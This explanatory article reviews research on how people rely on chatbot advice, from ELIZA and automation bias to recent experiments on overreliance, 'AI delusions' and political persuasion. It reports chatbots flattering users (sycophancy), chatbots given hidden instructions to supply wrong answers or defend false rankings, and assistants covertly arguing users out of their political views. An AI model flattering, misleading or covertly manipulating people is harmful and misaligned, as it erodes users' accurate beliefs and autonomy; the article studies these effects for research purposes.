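# How people respond to suggestions from AI chatbots, and when this becomes dependence or delusion

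## What is a suggestion from a chatbot, and what can go wrong when people respond to it?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. People ask them for facts, help with writing and advice about their own lives, then follow the answer, argue with it or ignore it. Research on how people respond began in psychology and in the study of automation in cockpits and factories. Psychiatrists have started studying it more recently, because some users have come out of long conversations with false beliefs that they would not give up.

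A suggestion from a chatbot is any output that proposes a belief, a judgement, a wording or an action. Suppose a woman writes an angry message to a friend who repeated something she said in confidence, then pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether to send it. The chatbot might propose the belief that the friend probably meant no harm, and the judgement that repeating the secret was still a breach of trust. It might also propose a wording, by drafting a calmer message, and an action, by advising her to sleep on it before sending anything.

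In practice the four overlap. If the calmer draft contains the word "betrayed" and she sends it, she has adopted a judgement along with the wording, perhaps without noticing. The belief about the friend's motives has very little evidence behind it, because the chatbot has only her account of the quarrel.

### How a chatbot comes to its answer

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a mathematical system with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers first train the model by having it repeatedly predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the values to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, whether a letter of apology or a string of insults.

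Developers therefore train the model further. People compare alternative answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model so that answers of the preferred sort become likelier. (People often like to hear that they are right, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.)

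Companies also write down how a model ought to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wanted its models to "empower users to make their own best decisions", without steering them towards an agenda, and to give critical feedback where appropriate. Anthropic has a comparable "constitution" for Claude, which it uses in training to produce artificial training material and to rank candidate answers, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). These documents describe the companies' aims, which a model can fail to meet.

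When the woman sends her question, the software passes the conversation so far to the model, which produces a reply piece by piece. When she writes again, the software passes in the longer conversation, so what she wrote about her friend at the start can still affect the tenth reply. Some chatbots also keep notes from earlier conversations and feed them into new ones, so a quarrel she mentioned in March can affect an answer in June.

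A search page would have listed several articles on quarrels between friends, by authors who disagree with one another and have never heard of her. The chatbot gives her one answer, in fluent prose, fitted to the story she told. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that the prose is just as fluent, and often just as confident, when the content is false, which makes errors hard to spot. She can also push back, which would change nothing on a search page. If she types that the friend has done this before and deserves what is coming, the chatbot's next reply may well be less critical of her angry draft, and if it isn't, she can keep pushing until it is.

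### Reliance, dependence and delusion

Reliance means acting on a chatbot's output or adopting it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust an automatic system but not have time to switch it on. The woman with the angry message may not think highly of chatbots but still send the calmer draft because it is late and she is tired.

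Nothing is wrong with that in itself. If sleeping on it is good advice and she does so, she has relied on the chatbot and done well. If she had sent the angry version at midnight because she refused to take a machine's advice about her friends, she would have made a mistake by not relying on it. Appropriate reliance means following suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

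Overreliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues define it, also has two forms. The first is accepting an output that is wrong. Suppose the chatbot wrongly attributes the friend's behaviour to envy. The woman has known her friend for ten years and has much better evidence than the chatbot, so she has overrelied if she accepts this explanation and writes it into her message. The second form is handing over a decision that one should have kept. If she asks whether to end the friendship and simply follows the chatbot's advice, she has arguably overrelied even if the advice was sensible.

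Both definitions assume that somebody can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. This is often possible for a diagnosis or a piece of computer code. But there is no accepted right answer about whether to end a friendship, and Ibrahim and colleagues think overreliance is harder to detect in such cases and may matter more. It is also hard to tell whether someone who acted as the chatbot suggested did so because of the suggestion. If the woman was going to wait until morning anyway, a researcher who sees only that she waited will wrongly credit the chatbot with her decision. Many experiments therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then measure how much their answer changes.

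Dependence is a pattern of continued use that a person finds hard to give up and that takes the place of her own abilities or other people. Pasting one message from a chatbot is not a sign of it. If, a year later, she cannot write to anyone without a draft from the chatbot, or tells it the things she used to tell her friends, her use begins to count as dependence, even if every draft was excellent.

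A delusion is a fixed false belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American psychiatric manual, which describes delusions as beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." The woman's envy theory may be false, but it is not a delusion if she drops it once her friend explains what happened. It would be closer to one if she came to believe that her friend was plotting against her and treated every denial as further proof. Psychosis is a broader clinical state of lost contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble with daily functioning.

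The press often uses the label "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying that the person has the other symptoms of psychosis. The delusional spirals in their paper's title are long exchanges in which the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief step by step.

### Research before the modern chatbot

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program scanned each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the highest-ranking one and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it needed to recognise only "you" and "me". It discarded the opening, swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If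 it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or occasionally returned to an earlier remark by the user. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty keywords.

Weizenbaum modelled ELIZA on a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing without losing the patient's trust. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so read understanding into its replies. Weizenbaum reported that some of them were very hard to convince that the program was not human. He thought this showed how easily a machine can create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement that deserves belief, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there".

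Weizenbaum later told his best-known story about ELIZA, which the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces through his writings. His secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is too strong in the clinical sense, because the secretary knew she was typing to a machine, and wanting privacy is not a fixed false belief. The story is also a single anecdote about a woman the project has been unable to identify.

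The more modest observation, that people readily attribute understanding to a computer that strings words together, is still known as the ELIZA effect. But ELIZA mostly turned users' statements into questions, so it was a poor test of whether people would take a machine's advice.

Evidence on this came from automation. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system had failed. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these two failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation. False alarms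 are a common cause of disuse, partly because most alarms can be false when faults are rare. If a fault occurs once in a thousand flights, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off wrongly on one flight in a hundred, about ten alarms in eleven will be false, and a crew will learn to ignore them.

Skitka measured misuse in the laboratory for *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with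 the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. This tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking is called automation bias.

Excessive trust in the aid does not explain the result very well, because the students underestimated its reliability. Asked afterwards, they put it at about 82 per cent, when it was really 94. They still relied on the aid too much, which is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the study as a warning for cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on what those twelve events are, since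 one missed engine fire is much more serious than twelve missed waypoints.

In the 2010s psychologists turned to forecasts, and at first seemed to find the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. But people who had first watched it forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who excuses their own choice of a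 slow route but stops trusting the GPS when it makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found people readier to listen. They had 202 participants guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one short of the truth) and let them guess again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it came from earlier participants. The measure was the weight a person gave to the advice:

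weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it fully. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. At those averages, a person who first guessed 143 pounds would raise the guess by nine pounds for the algorithm and by six for other people. In a later experiment, professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

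The two results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgement, and people give too little weight to almost anyone's advice when the alternative is their own opinion. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other advisers. Logg and colleagues also note that in the earlier studies, participants who had *not* seen the model err chose it more often than they chose the human. So the studies of "algorithm aversion" did not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although later authors often cited them as if they did.

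In a later meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, researchers tried to identify when each reaction occurs. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu explains that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and they see no need for a personal touch. MIT Sloan reports that predicting sales is such a task. Advice about an angry message to a friend presumably is not, so by this account people would be wary of taking it from a machine. But the admissions model applied the same formula to every student, whereas a chatbot's reply draws on the user's own story and often repeats her own words, so it may well feel personal enough.

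## How often do people follow a chatbot's suggestions, and what makes them resist?

Most people who take a personal problem to a chatbot later say they followed its advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the largest trial on this, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

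Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even in the hobby conversations. A keen walker who is advised to try a new route, and does, can truthfully say she followed the advice. Some people who discussed a problem presumably also did what they had already planned. The trial had no group who discussed a problem and got no advice, or got it from a person, so it cannot show how much of this behaviour the chatbot caused. The results are also self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

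People often reported following the chatbot's advice even on serious matters. The researchers measured the severity of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with one that a language model made from the transcript. Reported following was highest for problems of middling severity and lowest for very severe ones, at 62 per cent. A language model also rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advised action would be. These stakes made no detectable difference, and people reported following even high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time.

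Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying, since users did not seem to become more careful when more depended on the answer. But being no more careful is a mistake only if the high-stakes advice was less reliable. When a chatbot advises someone to see a doctor about a lump, the high stakes are a reason to go. The trial's safety filter also replaced any message that a second model flagged as harmful. Even without the filter, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message, so there was very little harmful advice to resist.

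The advice did not make people feel better either. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who said they followed the advice had improved more than those who said they had not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who carry out plans would have felt better anyway.

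### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people follow a chatbot's bad advice, using seven puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each question if they wanted to. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with equally confident explanations for both.

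Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The researchers observed this by comparing what the chatbot proposed with what the participant typed. People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 against 65 for those working alone, and confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

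Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as one does with a calculator. To measure the two, they examined cases where someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. They counted giving that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. Across their three experiments, 73.2 per cent of these cases were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

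This is a crude measure of scrutiny, because the wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. A participant might decide that the ball costs ten cents, open the chat to check, read "ten cents" and type it in. The chatbot failed to correct her mistake but didn't cause it. We can roughly adjust for this by comparing the results with those of the group who worked alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all questions, but people opened the chat on only 53 per cent of them. If the advice had no effect on the other questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those where people did open the chat. So of every 80 wrong answers that people accepted, about 27 replaced an answer that they would have got right. They would have got most of the other 53 wrong anyway.

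The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds a question. On the one question that everybody had to answer without the chatbot, the timer cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the timer, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right, which is better than people did alone without a timer, and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. The timer did not make people follow wrong answers more often (72.3 per cent, against 74.6 without it), but those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to work out the right one in the time left.

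In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, but still accepted more than half. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent against 87.6, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which caused the improvement. If it was the feedback, the result may not carry over to ordinary use, where people seldom learn straight away that a chatbot has misled them.

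### Giving up "I don't know"

Declining is often the best response to a question one can't answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in the text from which language models learn, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. In one experiment, 310 people either answered alone or could click to see the model's answer. Those answering alone declined 44 per cent of the questions, compared with 3 per cent for those who could click.

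In three further experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the last of the three, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
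|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people, reminded of the stakes at every question) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people, AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right on average and people with it 9.2 per cent. So the AI did more than fill in blanks. It also displaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given. Study 2 was the only one to ask about confidence. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with the AI. With stakes the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. (The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits only the second pair.)

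In Study 3, financial incentives helped a little, reducing the average number of times people asked for the AI's answer from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raising their accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would make people more willing to decline to answer, and that access to the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening. Yet people with the AI kept answering at a loss, even though they could have written "I don't know" to all six questions without losing anything. Based on the Study 3 averages, they lost about six cents a question, while people without the AI lost half a cent.

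### Whether it is sensible to defer

It is sensible to follow a usually reliable source, even when it turns out to be wrong. If a friend with a good memory for films tells you that the turtle in *Momo* is green, "I don't know" is no longer quite the honest answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the chatbot in their experiments cannot be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because its advice was nearly always wrong. This isn't convincing, because whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what a person has reason to believe, and the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the chatbot would get wrong. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, were also frequently right about all but the hardest of the six questions.

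Shaw and Nave's results make it possible to work out how reliable a chatbot must be before access to it pays. Let p be the share of questions on which it is right, A a person's accuracy when working alone, R her accuracy when the advice is right and W her accuracy when it is wrong. With access she will answer correctly, on average, a share p × R + (1 − p) × W of the time. This is greater than A when

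p > (A − W) ÷ (R − W)

In the first experiment, accuracy was about 46 per cent without the chatbot, 71 per cent with access to it when it was right, and 31 per cent when it was wrong. Access therefore improves average accuracy if the chatbot is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, since (46 − 31) ÷ (71 − 31) = 0.375 (the unrounded figures give about 36 per cent). This threshold is low because people were bad at these puzzles and had more to gain from good advice than to lose from bad. Even the rigged chatbot, which was right about half the time, raised average accuracy from 46 to 51 per cent. One that was right nine times in ten would raise it to 67 per cent. Somebody who copied that chatbot's answer to every question would score 90 per cent, so people would do worse by never using it than by always copying it.

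The break-even point, meaning how often a chatbot must be right for its advice to improve accuracy overall, depends on the user's own ability. In the third experiment, people given money and feedback answered 64.2 per cent of questions correctly alone, 81.0 per cent with right advice and 45.5 per cent with wrong advice. Their break-even point was therefore about 53 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for the control group. Both figures are approximate because each person answered only one question alone. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If the wrong answers concern drug doses and the right ones concern film trivia, a chatbot can be right far more often than the break-even point and still do harm.

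The objection is correct about deference as a general policy, but it doesn't address the main failure, that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants in the first experiment followed right answers only 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A more reliable chatbot makes fewer errors, but people still follow those errors almost as often as they follow correct answers. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. A chatbot that is excellent on most subjects can still misjudge the motives of a user's friend when it has heard only the user's side of a quarrel.

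Two other results suggest that participants were following the AI without much thought, rather than deferring to a source they had judged reliable. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only about five. In the film experiments, people asked for the AI's answer less often when money was at stake. Looking at it was free, so if they had thought it the best source available, they should have asked at least as often. It seems more likely that they had doubts all along but acted on them only when ignoring them could cost ten cents.

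### Trust, thinking and checking

People who trust AI more are more likely to follow it, whether or not it is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they opened the chat more often, and their odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much somebody enjoys effortful thinking, opened the chat less and did better on the questions where it was wrong. Once they had opened it, though, they were not reliably less likely to accept a wrong answer, so they seem to have done better mainly because they opened it less. High scorers on a short intelligence test did reject more wrong answers after opening the chat, but this result did not recur in the second experiment.

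These participants could check the chatbot only against their own reasoning. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let 199 people look anything up. Each answered six hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, right for three and wrong for three, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Most people were consistent about checking, with 82 opening ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened other websites, but those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to do so. When they did want to look further, they tended to ask the same chatbot.

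Participants who checked websites did no better than those who didn't. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a diligent participant could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's error and count it as confirmation. One question was which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages name the elephants that passed the test five years later. Participants who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, but perhaps only because they were better at research. The same person did no better on questions where she consulted more of these tools.

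Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. Some participants got neutral answers, and others got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the subject further. The odds that people would agree with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth probably makes people more agreeable in general, although Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth did not change how much people checked or measurably lower their accuracy. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had only 199 participants, all of them willing to install tracking software.

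Trust, like warmth, makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's suggestions, good or bad. It made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Familiarity with chatbots and common AI terms seemed more useful, because people who had it did better when the chatbot was wrong and no measurably worse when it was right. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, however, people with more general experience of using chatbots were more likely to report following the advice, as were younger people and religious believers. The trial does not explain why.

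### Reasons, and what people say about machine advisers

Users who cannot check a chatbot's answer can still consider the reasons for it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday moral dilemmas to test whether people do consider them. A language model gave recommendations with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. In another experiment, the model's past performance did not affect how persuasive its advice was. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

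*Justification optional* describes an experiment in which 1,269 people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. This was equally true of those who believed the adviser was human, so people's indifference to reasons may not be specific to advice from machines.

People's stated views of machine advisers can also differ from how they respond to them. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies, with 2,604 participants in total, in which people were averse to artificial moral advisers. Even when participants agreed with a machine's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. Participants in the first experiment by Landes and colleagues likewise rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the language model's advice changed their judgements as much as the human advice did.

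It is not obvious how to square this with the puzzle experiments, where trust mattered a great deal. One possibility is that the two measure different things. Shaw and Nave compared people who trust AI in general with people who don't, whereas Landes and colleagues asked about a particular adviser. Another is that moral dilemmas have no answer key. A participant who learns that the ball costs five cents has caught the chatbot out, and nothing so decisive is likely to happen in an argument about whether to break a promise. (Whether a chatbot can shift political opinions in the same way is a question for the next section.)

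### Personalisation

A chatbot that knows more about its user might give better advice, or just more persuasive advice. Luettgau and colleagues gave some of their chatbots the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers, which raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Changing how strongly the instructions stressed safety, or how practical the advice should be, made no reliable difference. The effect of personal information was small, but these chatbots had only questionnaire answers and demographic details, while some commercial chatbots have notes from months of conversation.

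In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied personalisation over a longer period. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in, a second group's had notes from the previous days' conversations, and a third group's had neither. After the first day, both personalised groups reported taking up less advice than the third. Uptake then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, which closed much of the gap with the third.

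Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. This could be true of the survey group. It cannot explain the other group's reaction, because on the first day the chatbot had no notes from earlier conversations. It did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, and the researchers concede that these may be what put people off.

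Those figures are self-reported, but the study ended with a test of how much people actually relied on a chatbot. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household object, with help from a chatbot whose suggestions were sometimes impossible, and they believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. The personalised groups accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the third group, so five days of personalised conversation did not make people noticeably worse at spotting them. The group whose chatbot kept notes accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, though this comes from an exploratory analysis. The test did not cover advice about participants' relationships, which they had spent the week discussing.

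### What overreliance looks like on the screen

Most of these studies record only people's final answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also logged the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices. For the summary and the trip plan, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. They then used a program to group similar stretches of behaviour and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low.

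In the trip-planning task, overreliant participants copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. More careful participants pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Careful participants also tended to read the task first, and several said they had a rough idea of their answer before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, overreliant participants went back to the chatbot for one item after another, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Careful participants read the chatbot's answer, then returned to the task and ranked the items themselves.

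Some of these groups are very small, and the behaviour may not have caused the errors. All the tasks had a time limit, so participants who were short of time might have pasted more and checked less. But the signs appear while the person is still working, so software could in principle react to them before the errors reach the finished work.

One of the groups, of only nine people, hesitated. They sat idle for a long time during the ranking task, then typed questions to the chatbot, deleting and rewriting as they went. Their doubts were justified, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend the false ranking with convincing explanations whenever anyone asked. The group eventually accepted its answer and showed high overreliance.

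## Can a chatbot change what people believe or remember?

People can use a chatbot's answer without believing it, so relying heavily on chatbots doesn't necessarily mean being persuaded by them. Researchers have mostly studied changes in belief by looking at political opinions, which are easy to compare before and after a conversation.

### Open argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. Their final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group who had no such conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven.

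GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 per cent further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52 per cent further. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also compared several things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Factor | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's training | 1.6 |
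| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, freely downloadable models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot too.

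Personalisation, which people often worry about, added the least to persuasion. Telling the model to use facts worked better than any of the seven other instructions the researchers tried, including instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Models made more checkable claims when given this instruction, and across the eight instructions each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

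When chatbots used more facts, they also made more errors. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy fell because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

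### Chatbots against expert persuaders

To judge whether nine points is a lot, it helps to know how far a person could shift opinions in the same chat window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders. Ordinary recruits shifted opinions by 4.7 points relative to a neutral chat, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 recruits by 7.2, and 19 professional canvassers by 6.9. The strongest group, 56 competitive debaters including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

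Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they managed 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, whereas the AI had been producing 294 words in under a second. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it made, which fits the earlier result about facts. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, but the comparison cannot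 isolate the effect of the claims because the limited AI also wrote less overall.

People can report a new opinion without giving anything up, so the researchers also measured donations. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for this charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

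Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's remaining 1.9-point effect on opinions is some evidence that people had really changed their minds, since someone who only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to keep reporting a changed opinion ten months later.

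### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to argue about it. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to bring up the topic, or have its chatbot bring it up and risk being discovered.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI assistant could change users' political views by covertly arguing against them during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice input and the other usual features, and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment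 to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant for the same period. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on basic income, the open conversation would have shifted the result by an estimated 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by an estimated one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

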